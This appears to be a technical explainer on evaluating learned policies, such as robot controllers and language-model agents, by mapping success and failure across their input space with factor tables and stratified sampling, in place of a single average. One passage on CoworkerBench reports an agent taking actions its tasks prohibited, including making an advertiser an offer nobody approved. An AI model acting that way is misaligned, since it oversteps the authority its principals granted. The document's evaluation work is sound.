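# Testing learned policies across their input space instead of by average success rate

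## What a single success rate leaves out

A learned policy is a system that has learned, from data or its own experience, to map observations to actions. Examples are a robot controller that turns camera images into arm movements and a language-model agent that reads a customer's request and changes a booking. Developers usually judge a policy by running it many times and reporting the share of runs that succeed. Testers who work across the input space instead try to find the conditions under which the policy works and those under which it fails. They choose the starting conditions deliberately, using methods mostly from statistics and software testing.

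A policy can have a high average success rate and still fail often from some starting states. In *Mulligan*, a paper on collecting training data for robots, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to pick up a square nut and fit it over a fixed peg. They then tested it 50 times from each of 80 starting states, which combined 2 nut positions along the table's x axis, 5 along its y axis and 8 angles. The policy succeeded in 85.95% of the 4,000 runs, but 94.8% of the failures came from the hardest quarter of the starting states.

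An 85.95% success rate over 4,000 runs means 562 failures, of which about 533 came from the 20 hardest states. The policy succeeded in about 47% of the 1,000 runs from those states. The other 60 states had 29 failures in 3,000 runs, a success rate of 99%. Someone who knew only the overall rate would expect roughly one failure in seven wherever the nut lay, which is far too low for the hardest states and far too high for the rest.

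The hardest quarter was picked after the results were in, so fresh runs from the same 20 states would probably do slightly better than 47%. Luck alone can't explain how concentrated the failures were, though. If all 80 states had shared the same 86% chance of success, the worst 20 would have had a little over a third of the failures, far below the actual 94.8%. The lattice also includes only the two ends of the 5 mm x range, so the test gives no direct evidence about the positions between them. The breakdown is for one training run, and two more policies that differed only in the random seed for training had success rates of 77.9% and 81.9% on the same lattice.

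Ankile and colleagues spread the starting states of the training episodes evenly over the whole range, so thin training data in the hard places doesn't explain this pattern. Their work with a real robot arm suggests a physical cause. In a similar task, human operators took longest when the nut was close to the robot's base with its handle pointing at the robot. In that position, the arm has to push the nut around with one finger before it can grasp it.

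### Runs, inputs and the average

A run, also called a rollout, trial or episode, is one execution of the policy from a chosen starting input until it succeeds, fails or times out. The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the usual definition in robotics, which is that the policy fails if it has not completed the task within the time limit. The test for agents is often stricter. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues gave agents 507 customer-service and office-support tasks and passed a run only if the company's database ended in exactly the right state, with no extra changes. Some tasks also required particular content in the agent's final reply.

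The input space is the set of all starting conditions and tasks on which the policy could be run. For the nut task, it is every position and angle of the nut. For a booking agent, it is every possible combination of request, customer record and company rules. The operational distribution gives each input x its share of actual use, w(x). The probability that a run from x succeeds, f(x), is usually strictly between 0 and 1 because repeated runs from the same input can end differently. In the tests by Li and colleagues, for instance, a second language model plays the customer and words its replies differently from one run to the next.

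The success rate is then the average of f over the operational distribution:

R = Σ w(x) · f(x)

For continuous inputs such as positions, an integral replaces the sum. R depends on w as well as on the policy. In *RoboRecover* (2026), six policies all succeeded at least 85.17% of the time on simulated robot tasks from the standard starting states. When the same tasks began from states that earlier robot actions had produced partway through, with the same instruction and success criterion, the best of the six succeeded 64.40% of the time. Each success rate applies only to the mix of inputs used to measure it.

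The formula also shows why more runs do not reveal how success varies across inputs. Suppose a tester draws a fresh input from the operational distribution for each run and records only pass or fail. Every run then succeeds with probability R, whatever the shape of f, so the number of successes in n runs follows a binomial distribution that depends only on n and R. No statistical test on these scores could distinguish a policy with an 86% chance of success everywhere from one with 47% on a quarter of the inputs and 99% on the rest. To tell them apart, the tester needs a record of which input produced which result, and enough runs in the bad quarter to notice the lower success rate.

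Adding error bars to the average does not show where a policy fails either. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a robotics paper, follows a reporting protocol that treats each run of a task as an independent draw with a single success probability p. From s successes in n runs, it computes how plausible each value of p is (a Beta distribution with parameters s+1 and n−s+1). For a whole benchmark, it pools the runs of all tasks. The paper states that the width of the resulting plot reflects the number of runs, "not variation across tasks". Pooled in this way, the 4,000 runs on the nut lattice would give an interval of about one percentage point either side of 86%, which is a precise estimate of the average but does not reveal the 20 bad states.

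### Agents with the same average

Language-model agents show the same effect, and here it can change which system a buyer ought to prefer. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of their 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 came out almost level, at 66.50% and 65.36%, a difference well within the margin of error. The results underneath look quite unlike each other:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
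|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all runs | 66.50% | 65.36% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 241 | 128 |
| Tasks passed in some runs | 160 | 334 |
| Tasks passed in none | 106 | 45 |
| Success rate on retail tasks | 80.71% | 76.33% |
| Success rate on booking tasks | 49.95% | 68.12% |

On most tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate f(x) is close to 1 or close to 0. GPT-5.4 has far more tasks with success rates in between. A hotel chain that chose by overall score would pick the model that does 18 points worse on bookings.

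Newer models still solve many tasks on some runs but not others. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday office work, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. For the 34.0% it solved only some of the time, whether a task counts as a success depends on which run is used.

Differences in an agent's scores can come mostly from the tasks rather than from chance. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured both sources of variation for one model, Sonnet, on 87 repeated tasks. The variance of Sonnet's scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task, so 78% of the variation came from which task the model faced. The variation between repeats was also uneven across tasks: the median task's score hardly changed, while the scores of the unstable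 tasks swung widely.

### How random draws miss small regions

A region is any part of the input space, and a failure region is one where the policy fails more often than a stated limit. The simplest way to look for failure regions is to draw inputs at random from the operational distribution, which works well for large regions but poorly for small ones.

If a region makes up a share p of the operational distribution, n independent runs drawn from that distribution will all miss it with probability (1−p)^n. For a region with a 1% share and 100 runs, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

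| Share of the region | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 4.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 74.1% | 36.8% |

These are the chances of never entering the region, but tests that enter it can still miss the problem if the policy sometimes succeeds there. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) gives the standard formula for ordinary software: if a program fails at an overall rate θ, then n independent random tests reveal at least one failure with probability 1−(1−θ)^n. A region with a 1% share where the policy fails half the time adds only 0.5 percentage points to θ. If the policy never fails elsewhere, 100 random runs have a 39% chance of producing at least one failure. A single failure would look like bad luck because the tester would have no other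 runs nearby to compare it with. Getting ten runs inside the region would take 1,000 random draws on average.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. The probability of zero failures in n runs is (1−θ)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for θ gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 100 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3%, and 1,000 give about 0.3%. The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Agent testers use the rule to decide how many runs they need. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) calculates that a claim of under 1% damaging outcomes needs a few hundred runs without one for each condition tested.

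The bound applies to the average over whatever the runs sampled. After 100 clean runs, a policy could still fail every time in a region with a 1% share of the inputs, since its overall failure rate would then be 1%, below the 3% bound. Bounding the failure rate within a region requires counting the runs inside it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the same 3/n rule works for subgroups such as age bands, with the size of the subgroup in place of n. If only five of the 100 clean runs fell in a region, the bound there is about 45%, calculated with the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few runs.

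### Estimating reliability and finding failures

Software testers met this problem long before learned policies existed. They distinguished two purposes that a single test campaign tends to mix, which Hamlet and Taylor call seeking confidence and seeking failure. Seeking confidence means estimating how often the program will fail in use, which requires test inputs that mimic the operational distribution. Seeking failure means finding where the program breaks, which is better done with strange inputs that are likely to cause trouble. The two sets of tests have little in common because inputs chosen to provoke failures don't represent daily use, and a tester who uses only representative inputs may seldom see a failure.

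Confidence is expensive. By Hamlet and Taylor's calculation, 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million clean runs on inputs from the operational distribution. A careful tester who divides the input space into 100 parts and runs one clean test in each can support only a failure rate below about 1 in 25, and a clever choice of parts does almost nothing to close that gap. (Their theorems comparing random tests with tests spread over such parts belong with stratified sampling.)

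In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) later asked whether operational testing or debug testing leaves a more reliable program once developers have fixed the faults it found. Debug testing does better when testers guess correctly where the faults lie, but it can use up the testing budget on failures that almost never occur in practice. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first. Their model assumes that a program always gives the same result on the same input. A learned policy instead has a probability of failure at each input, so one run doesn't settle what happens there, and both kinds of testing become harder.

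The average is still the right thing to report when the question is about totals. An operator can estimate how many of next month's 10,000 jobs will need a human to step in by multiplying 10,000 by 1−R, provided the test inputs have the same mix as those jobs. The average is also the right basis for choosing between two policies that will do identical work. But it depends on the mix. If the 20 hard states of the nut task made up half of all starts instead of a quarter, the same policy's success rate would fall from 86% to about 73%.

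An average also treats all failures as equally bad, and Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure does the same. In *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 32 tasks on some runs but not others, and in 16 of those tasks a failing run included an action the task prohibited. In one case the agent made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. A success rate counts that run the same as one where the agent just left the work unfinished.

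## Describing the input space by factors, levels and constraints

To choose starting conditions deliberately, a tester needs a description of the input space, usually a table. Each row is a factor, meaning one way inputs vary, such as the lighting over a robot's table or the behaviour of an agent's tools. The row lists the factor's levels, the values the tester will try. Choosing one level for every factor gives a configuration, which the tester turns into an actual input and runs the policy on.

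Before the first run, the tester must choose the factors, their levels and what to hold fixed, and identify which combinations are impossible. Mistakes here affect every later result, and more runs do not correct them.

### Equivalence classes and the category-partition method

The idea comes from software testing. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the tester expects a program to treat alike, so one can represent the rest. Testers had used such classes since the early days of computing but had no systematic way to form them. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) introduced a systematic method. The tester reads the specification and marks every phrase that describes how the program's behaviour depends on a property of its input or surroundings. Each property becomes a category (a factor), which the tester divides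 into choices (levels).

Testers take the categories from the specification, but they can also use past bugs and the code to select the choices within each category. For a sorting program, a tester might divide the size of the list into 0, 1, 2 to 100, and over 100, because empty and single-item lists often cause errors. A tester who knows that the program reserves memory in blocks of 256 would add sizes just below, at and just above 256.

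Ostrand and Balcer's main example is a command that prints the lines of a file containing a given pattern. Its seven categories have 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 choices, which makes 1,944 combinations. Many are contradictory, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks. Constraints, which are rules about which choices can occur together, cut the number to 678. The tester then marks four choices that always cause an error, such as a missing file, and tests each once instead of with every possible pattern. That leaves 125 tests. Testing three unusual choices only once each reduces the total to 40.

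Only the first of these cuts carries over safely to learned policies, because an empty pattern can't contain blanks, whatever program reads it. The later cuts are safe only if a missing file produces the same error every time. A language-model agent whose payment tool fails might apologise to a polite customer but promise a pushy one money that never arrives, so testing the tool failure once would not be enough.

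In practice, the method found faults but missed others. One engineer wrote specifications for 91 procedures of a version-control system in about three weeks, and the resulting 1,022 tests exposed 39 bugs. An independent group then found 19 more faults in the implementation.

### A table for a refund agent

One invented example is an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's messages, looks up the order with software tools and can send money back. The shop accepts refund requests up to 30 days after purchase.

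| Factor | Levels | Where the tester found it |
|---|---|---|
| Request type | damaged item; unwanted item; wrong item sent; order not yet shipped | refund policy |
| Position relative to the refund deadline | before the last day; on the last day; after it | refund policy |
| State of the customer record | complete; purchase date missing; two conflicting entries | past failures |
| Tool behaviour | works normally; times out once; returns out-of-date data | logs |
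| User manner | polite; vague; pushy | support staff |
| Language | English; Spanish | logs |

The table has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 648 configurations. A tester working only from the specification would have found just the first two factors. Shops rarely write down how an agent should behave when a lookup times out, so the tester has to learn from logs that this happens.

A small detail of the rules can determine which combinations are possible. This shop counts the 30 days from purchase, so an order can still be waiting to ship after the deadline, and all 648 configurations can occur. If the shop counted from delivery, an unshipped order could not be on the last day or past it. This constraint would remove two of the three deadline levels for one of the four request types, which is 108 configurations, leaving 540. Later counts for this agent use the purchase-date rule and include all 648.

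Anything not in the table either stays fixed or varies without being recorded. Here the tester might fix the agent's model version, the text of the refund policy and the order size at one item. The results then apply only to single-item orders under that policy. The tester also needs to specify the correct outcome for each configuration. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on an unwanted item after the deadline, the agent should refuse.

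### Operational design domains

In automated driving, the outer limits of such a table are called the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to operate. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, and that they take effect in January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft rules, says manufacturers must describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. Each of these is a factor, and its limits determine which levels a tester may draw. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* includes a drafting paper on using the domain to identify test scenarios.

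The wording of an entry can cause a dispute. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". The experts reviewing it noted that a table in the draft already listed animals as relevant to a vehicle's operation. Testers who work from a table that omits animals have no reason to include them in their tests.

Only failures inside the domain count against the system's claimed performance. If the car's domain excludes snow, a failed run in snow doesn't count, but someone has to keep the car out of snow. The refund agent's domain might be single-item orders in two languages, so a request in a third language would be outside it.

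### Factor tables for robot policies

The largest published tables of factors and levels for learned policies are for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters the 40 tasks of LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, along seven factors divided into 21 components.

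| Factor | What varies | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | distance (1.01 to 2 times the original), position around the scene, orientation (2° to 10°) | 1,599 |
| Robot's initial state | starting joint positions of the arm | 1,550 |
| Language | instructions reworded by a language model | 1,537 |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | textures of the room and work surface | 1,076 |
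| Sensor noise | four kinds of blur, and fog | 1,601 |
| Object layout | extra objects, or the target moved | 1,525 |

Each of the 10,030 variants changes one of the seven factors, and Fei and colleagues tested combinations in a separate experiment. The variants do not sample the ranges evenly, because the team generated 2,000 candidates per factor, removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, and then balanced the rest across components. This process removed nearly half of the background candidates and a fifth of the camera candidates. A success rate on the remaining variants is therefore not the success rate over the ranges in the table.

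The total score weights each factor by its number of variants (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *DIVA*). The policy OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% with this weighting and 71.4% when its seven factor scores are averaged equally. Neither weighting is based on how often a real robot encounters a moved camera or a foggy lens.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, were stricter about what could enter their table. They admitted a factor only if at least two earlier studies had reported it and if it affected the policy by an identifiable visual, spatial or control route. This produced 11 factors, with 33 adjustable attributes. The team then tried candidate values in the simulator and kept a value only if it passed three checks:

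- The change altered the property it was meant to alter, and a person could see the difference if it was a visual one.
- The altered task still started correctly and remained physically possible.
- The instruction, goal, required type of skill and success criteria stayed the same.

The checks left 268 values. With these checks, a tester can attribute a drop in success to the change and not to a broken or different task. But the entry rule excludes any factor that only one team has noticed, including one peculiar to the tester's own robot. A tester with failure logs should add factors from those logs even if nobody has published on them.

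A taxonomy can help a tester notice gaps. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes to a task by whether they alter what the robot sees, the instruction, or the movements needed to succeed. A change can alter one, two or all three of these, which gives seven categories that cover every change affecting the policy's inputs or required behaviour. Within these categories, Gao and colleagues list 22 axes drawn from the literature, and they expect others to extend the list. The axes include properties that no camera shows, such as an object's mass or the friction of a surface.

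Even their own real-robot benchmark covers only part of the list. It has 55 altered conditions on 13 axes, plus 4 unaltered tasks, and testing three policies five times on each of these took 885 runs.

### How a factor table misleads

A missing factor has different effects depending on whether the tester fixed it or let it vary. Suppose the refund agent mishandles orders paid for with gift cards. If payment methods vary in the tests but are not in the table, runs of the same configuration will give different results with no visible cause. The agent's own randomness can also cause this, so the tester should repeat some exact inputs. If each input nearly always passes or nearly always fails, but inputs within one configuration differ, a factor is probably missing. If every test order was paid for by credit card, the failures will appear only in use. Gao and colleagues' comparison of earlier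 benchmarks shows, for example, that three simulated benchmarks, FactorWorld, KitchenShift and Colosseum, never varied the instruction, so their results could not reveal a policy that misread it.

Levels can be too coarse to isolate a failure. The layout factor in *LIBERO-Plus* combines adding irrelevant objects with moving the object that the robot must pick up. When Fei and colleagues tested the two separately, several policies did almost as well with the extra objects but much worse when the target moved. The combined score suggested a moderate weakness to "layout", which describes neither case. A success rate in the middle of the range is a reason to split a level and test the parts separately, although it can also come from an inconsistent policy.

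A factor can also lack the level that would reveal a problem. Rewording the instructions in *LIBERO-Plus* hurt the policies less than most other changes, but this was weak evidence of language understanding. Every rewording kept the required action the same, so a policy that ignored language could still pass. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different target object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies usually went for the original object. Gao and colleagues' taxonomy puts rephrasing and naming a new target on separate axes because only the second requires the robot to do something different.

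Invalid inputs produce failures that no policy could avoid. A camera might move so far that the target is out of view, or a test might require a refund on an order that isn't in the simulated database. Typically, every policy fails on these inputs every time, but the same can happen on very hard tasks. The hardest level of *LIBERO-Plus* consists of variants that none of four chosen models solved, and the results alone can't show which of them are possible. A successful demonstration proves that a task is possible. Xiao and colleagues found 27 unaltered scenarios in which all 12 of their policies scored zero. For the 21 used in training, they recorded 50 successes each by steering the robot with a hand controller. For a refund agent, a person or a short script could provide the demonstration by solving the configuration with the same tools.

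The range of values tested for each factor can determine which factor appears to matter most. Xiao and colleagues ran two policies on 18 scenarios and measured how much of its normal performance each policy kept after each change, with 100 meaning no loss. Average scores ranged from 13.6 to 89.0 across the changes to the robot's starting position. As the camera image shifted further, the average fell overall from 102.5 to 64.2. A tester who compared the largest image shift with the gentlest change of starting position would conclude that image shift was the bigger problem, but one who used the harshest change of starting position would conclude the opposite.

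Diffuse light looked harmless in the same experiment, at 91.7 to 102.7, but only over the range tested. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, the policies they tested failed almost every time. *RoboSeed* (2026), which ran another policy on *LIBERO-Plus*, cautions that the benchmark's categories differ in difficulty and composition, so comparing their scores does not establish causes. A ranking of factors is useful only if each factor's range matches what the policy will meet in use, and the tester should publish the ranges next to the ranking.

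### Why a stratum is almost never homogeneous

A tester can treat each configuration, or a group of configurations, as a stratum. Strata are non-overlapping regions, fixed before testing, that together make up the input space. With equivalence classes, testers originally hoped that one run would be enough to judge a whole region. This works only if the region is homogeneous, which Hamlet and Taylor define as the program succeeding on every input in the region or failing on every one.

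Hamlet and Taylor show what it would take to guarantee this. The tester would group the inputs by the output the specification requires, group them again by the output the program actually gives, and intersect the two groupings. All inputs in a resulting class share a required output and an actual output, so the program is right on all of them or wrong on all of them. But to draw these classes, the tester must already know the program's output for every input, and could then compare those outputs with the specification directly, without testing.

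In practice, testers draw strata with less knowledge, and the strata mix successes with failures. One configuration of the refund agent (a damaged item, on the last day, with a complete record, working tools and a polite customer writing in English) contains many conversations that differ in price, product and wording. Even a single input can give mixed results. The output files for *RoboSeed* held duplicate results for 101 *LIBERO-Plus* variants, and the duplicates conflicted for three of them.

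Splitting the strata further helps when the tester has a reason to expect a difference within them. Hamlet and Taylor recommend sampling evenly within each class, since any known reason to favour some of its inputs would also be a reason to divide it. But each added factor multiplies the number of configurations. With 1,296 runs, a tester can try each of the refund agent's 648 configurations twice. Adding order value as a seventh factor with three levels makes 1,944 configurations, so even at one run each, a third would go untested.

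## Stratified sampling: dividing the runs among regions

In stratified sampling, the tester decides before testing how many runs each stratum will get, instead of leaving this to chance. Statisticians developed the method to estimate averages more accurately from the same number of observations. Software testers later argued over whether it also finds more failures. The best way to divide the runs depends on whether the tester wants to estimate an average or find failures.

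### Estimating the average from strata

The tester first works out each stratum's share of the operational distribution, W_i, and gives the stratum a number of runs, n_i. For each run, the tester draws a fresh input at random from the stratum, following the proportions in which those inputs occur in use. If p̂_i is the share of the stratum's runs that succeed, the estimate of the overall success rate R is

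R̂ = Σ W_i · p̂_i

The variance measures how much this estimate would change from one repetition of the whole test to another:

Var(R̂) = Σ W_i² · p_i(1 − p_i) / n_i

Here p_i is the true success rate in stratum i. A single pass-or-fail run has variance p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging n_i runs divides this variance by n_i, and weighting the average by W_i multiplies it by W_i². The strata's terms add up because the draws in different strata are independent. *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977) proves the general case.

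Differences between strata do not add to the variance of the estimate. If a policy always succeeded in some strata and always failed in the others, the estimate would have no error, provided the strata's shares were right. A tester who guesses the shares for a product with no usage logs may get a biased average, and more runs will not remove the bias.

There are three common ways to divide n runs among k strata:

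- Proportional allocation follows the strata's shares: n_i = n · W_i.
- Equal allocation ignores the shares: n_i = n / k.
- Neyman allocation makes n_i proportional to W_i · σ_i, where σ_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)) is the standard deviation of a single run. It gives the smallest possible variance for a fixed number of runs.

Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, shows that proportional allocation lowers the variance of purely random draws by exactly (1/n) · Σ W_i(p_i − R)². Neyman allocation lowers it by a further (1/n) · Σ W_i(σ_i − σ̄)², where σ̄ is the weighted average of the σ_i. Proportional allocation is therefore never worse than random draws, but it helps only if success rates differ between strata, and moderate differences help little. In the lecture notes *Stratified Sampling* (2025), random draws from two equal-sized strata have only 4% more variance than proportional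 allocation when the success rates are 40% and 60%, but 2.8 times as much when they are 10% and 90%.

The nut-fitting policy of Ankile and colleagues is close to the second case. Suppose a tester gives it 200 new runs, with the 20 hard starting states as one stratum and the other 60 as another, and the success rates stay at 47% and 99%. The standard error of the average (the square root of the variance) is then 2.5 percentage points with random draws, 1.9 with proportional allocation and 1.4 with Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation assigns about 125 of the runs to the hard states, and random draws would need about 600 runs to reach the same standard error. But the tester has to know the hard states beforehand, and Ankile and colleagues used 4,000 runs to find them.

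### Accurate averages and rare strata

Rare strata call for a different allocation. Suppose the refund agent's tools work normally for 95% of requests, time out once for 4% and return out-of-date data for 1%, and that the agent succeeds in 95%, 80% and 50% of these cases. A tester could divide 300 runs as follows:

| | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with normal tools | 285 | 272 | 100 |
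| Runs with one time-out | 12 | 21 | 100 |
| Runs with out-of-date data | 3 | 7 | 100 |
| Standard error, overall success rate | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error, success rate with out-of-date data | 29 points | 19 points | 5 points |

Random draws would give a standard error of 1.4 points for the overall success rate, so stratifying hardly improves that estimate here. Equal allocation makes the estimate less accurate, but it is the only allocation that gives a usable success rate for out-of-date data. With proportional allocation, there is a one in eight chance that all three runs with out-of-date data succeed and the tester sees no problem.

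Proportional allocation is therefore a safe choice for estimating the average, and Neyman allocation is better if the tester has good estimates of σ_i. Equal allocation suits a tester who wants to compare strata or find failures in rare ones. A tester with both aims can set a minimum number of runs per stratum and divide the rest proportionally. If the allocation isn't proportional, the tester has to compute the average with the weighted formula. Under equal allocation, the raw share of successes here would be about 75%, while the true rate is 94%.

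Neyman allocation is a poor tool for finding failures because a stratum where the policy always fails has σ_i = 0 and would get no runs. This makes sense only if you already know the failure rate there and want just the average. The formula can also account for runs that take different amounts of time or money. If a run in stratum i uses c_i of the testing budget, the best n_i is proportional to W_i · σ_i / √c_i, which moves runs away from long or expensive tasks.

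In practice, the tester doesn't know σ_i and has to estimate it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a two-step method for language models that treats each question as a stratum. The tester asks every question a few times, estimates σ_i from the answers, and divides the remaining queries by Neyman's rule. Too few runs in the first step can give a misleading estimate. A stratum with a 90% success rate passes both of two trial runs 81% of the time. When that happens, its estimated σ_i is zero and it gets no further runs. *Stratified Sampling* warns that Neyman allocation with badly wrong values can be less accurate than random draws.

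Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured this danger and proposed a remedy. One more run in stratum i reduces the variance in proportion to W_i²σ_i² / (n_i(n_i + 1)). Their method uses this quantity to choose the stratum for each run, with σ_i² drawn at random from the values still plausible given the results so far, rather than fixed at a single estimate. A stratum with few runs has a wide range of plausible values, so the method still sometimes chooses it. On a data set of online comments, stratified by a model's confidence about each comment, the method's error stayed within about 8% of the error with known σ_i and was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation. When the first step was small, rules that relied on the early estimates could do more than ten times worse.

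Another way to estimate σ_i is to use a smaller model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each benchmark question ten times. They grouped the questions by how much these answers disagreed in meaning, and used the smaller model's consistency to guess σ_i for the larger one. This reduced the squared error of the estimated score by up to 28% compared with random draws. To limit the harm from a bad guess, they added 0.75 to every guessed σ_i. Since σ_i is at most 0.5 for pass-or-fail results, no group could be sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. The benchmarks used questions with checkable answers. For agents, running even a small model ten times on every task could take more compute than the method saves.

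### The dispute over finding failures

Software testers disagreed about whether to use partition testing, which takes at least one test from every stratum, or random testing, which ignores the strata. In a well-known 1979 textbook, Glenford Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while another textbook of the time recommended it for a program's final tests. Duran and Ntafos (1984) used simulations to compare the two methods in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*.

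They compared the probabilities of finding at least one failure. For n random tests, this is again 1 − (1 − θ)^n, where θ is the overall failure rate. If stratum i has failure rate θ_i and gets n_i tests, the probability is

1 − Π(1 − θ_i)^(n_i)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all strata. In the simulations, which Hamlet and Taylor describe in detail, there were 25 or 50 strata with one test each. Each stratum had a 2% chance of failing on at least 98% of its inputs and otherwise failed on less than 4.9%. Such nearly uniform strata ought to favour partition testing. Yet 32 random tests were as effective on average as one test in each of 25 strata, so partition testing paid off only if drawing up the strata cost less than seven extra tests.

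Hamlet and Taylor found this hard to believe, so they varied the number of strata, the number of tests in each and how uniform the strata were. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They then put failures in strata that random tests seldom reached. With 24 such strata, partition testing was clearly better if each stratum had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was better if the chance was 0.1%. They concluded that partition testing gains only from taking more tests where failures are likely, and that uniform strata matter much less.

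*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defended partition testing, arguing that some of the published conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much time the analysis behind a systematic method can take before random testing becomes more efficient. For learned policies, the answer depends mostly on how much time and effort each run takes. An afternoon spent on a factor table is little work compared with hundreds of runs on a real robot, but it may not be worth it when a simulator can do thousands of runs overnight.

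### What proportional allocation guarantees

In 1991, Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng used proof instead of simulation to show that if all strata are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. T.Y. Chen and Y.T. Yu extended this in 1994 to strata of any size under proportional allocation. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews these results and a later proof that only proportional allocation guarantees this for every program.

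Under proportional allocation, stratified testing is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure, because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary weighted average of the same numbers. Random testing misses every failure with probability (1 − θ)^n, where 1 − θ is the weighted average of the strata's success rates. Proportional allocation sets n_i = n · W_i, so stratified testing misses every failure with probability (Π(1 − θ_i)^(W_i))^n, where the product is the weighted geometric mean of the same success rates. The two probabilities are equal only when all the strata have the same success rate, and stratified testing helps most when failures are concentrated.

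For example, take 10 equal strata, an overall failure rate of 5% and 20 runs. Random testing finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, wherever the failures are. With two runs in each stratum, the probability depends on where they are:

| Where the failures are | Chance of finding one with two runs per stratum |
|---|---|
| All in one stratum, which fails 50% of the time | 75% |
| In two strata, each failing 25% of the time | 68% |
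| In five strata, each failing 10% of the time | 65% |
| Spread evenly over all ten | 64% |

Random testing would need about 27 runs to reach 75%. But if the tester runs the bad stratum only once and puts the other 19 runs elsewhere, the chance of finding a failure is 50%, which is worse than with random draws. Only proportional allocation carries the guarantee, because any other allocation gives some stratum less than its share, and random testing does better if all the failures are in that stratum and are rare enough.

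Proportional allocation often gives fractional numbers of runs. If two strata make up 64% and 36% of the inputs, ten runs would divide into 6.4 and 3.6. Chen and colleagues describe a simple rule in which every stratum gets one run and each further run goes to the stratum with the lowest sampling rate so far, which gives 6 and 4 here. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, prove that 7 and 3 is at least as good if the larger stratum has the higher failure rate. The tester needs to know only which rate is higher, and may be able to judge that from a task's complexity or past failures. Following this argument to the extreme would mean putting every run in the stratum with the highest failure rate, but Chan and colleagues advise against that because the tests would miss all problems elsewhere.

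In practice, proportional stratified sampling improves only modestly on random testing. Chen and colleagues report that when researchers planted errors in published programs and took one test from each of n equal-sized strata, the improvement ranged from negligible to 27% and averaged about 7.5%. Simeon Ntafos, who had worked on the 1984 simulations, objected in 1998 that proportional allocation merely forces what random testing does on average. Chen and colleagues replied that it also ensures at least one test in every stratum. If a stratum has a 0.1% share and always fails, 100 random runs would probably miss it, but a single run placed there is certain to expose the failure. Because that run far exceeds the stratum's proportional share of 100 runs, a tester who adds it covers the rare case but gives up the strict guarantee of doing at least as well as random testing.

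### Unknown failure rates and delivered reliability

The proofs treat each stratum's failure rate as a fixed number. Testers don't know these rates beforehand, so *Partition testing vs. random testing* (Gutjahr, 1999) models them as random quantities. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing does worst when the rates are equal, and with k strata it can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

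An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten strata, and one of them makes up nearly all of actual use. In each stratum, independently, there is a 1% chance that the policy fails on every input and a 99% chance that it never fails. Ten runs drawn at random from actual use almost all land in the large stratum, so they find a failure about 1% of the time. One run in each stratum finds a failure 9.6% of the time, but nearly all the extra failures are in situations that hardly ever occur.

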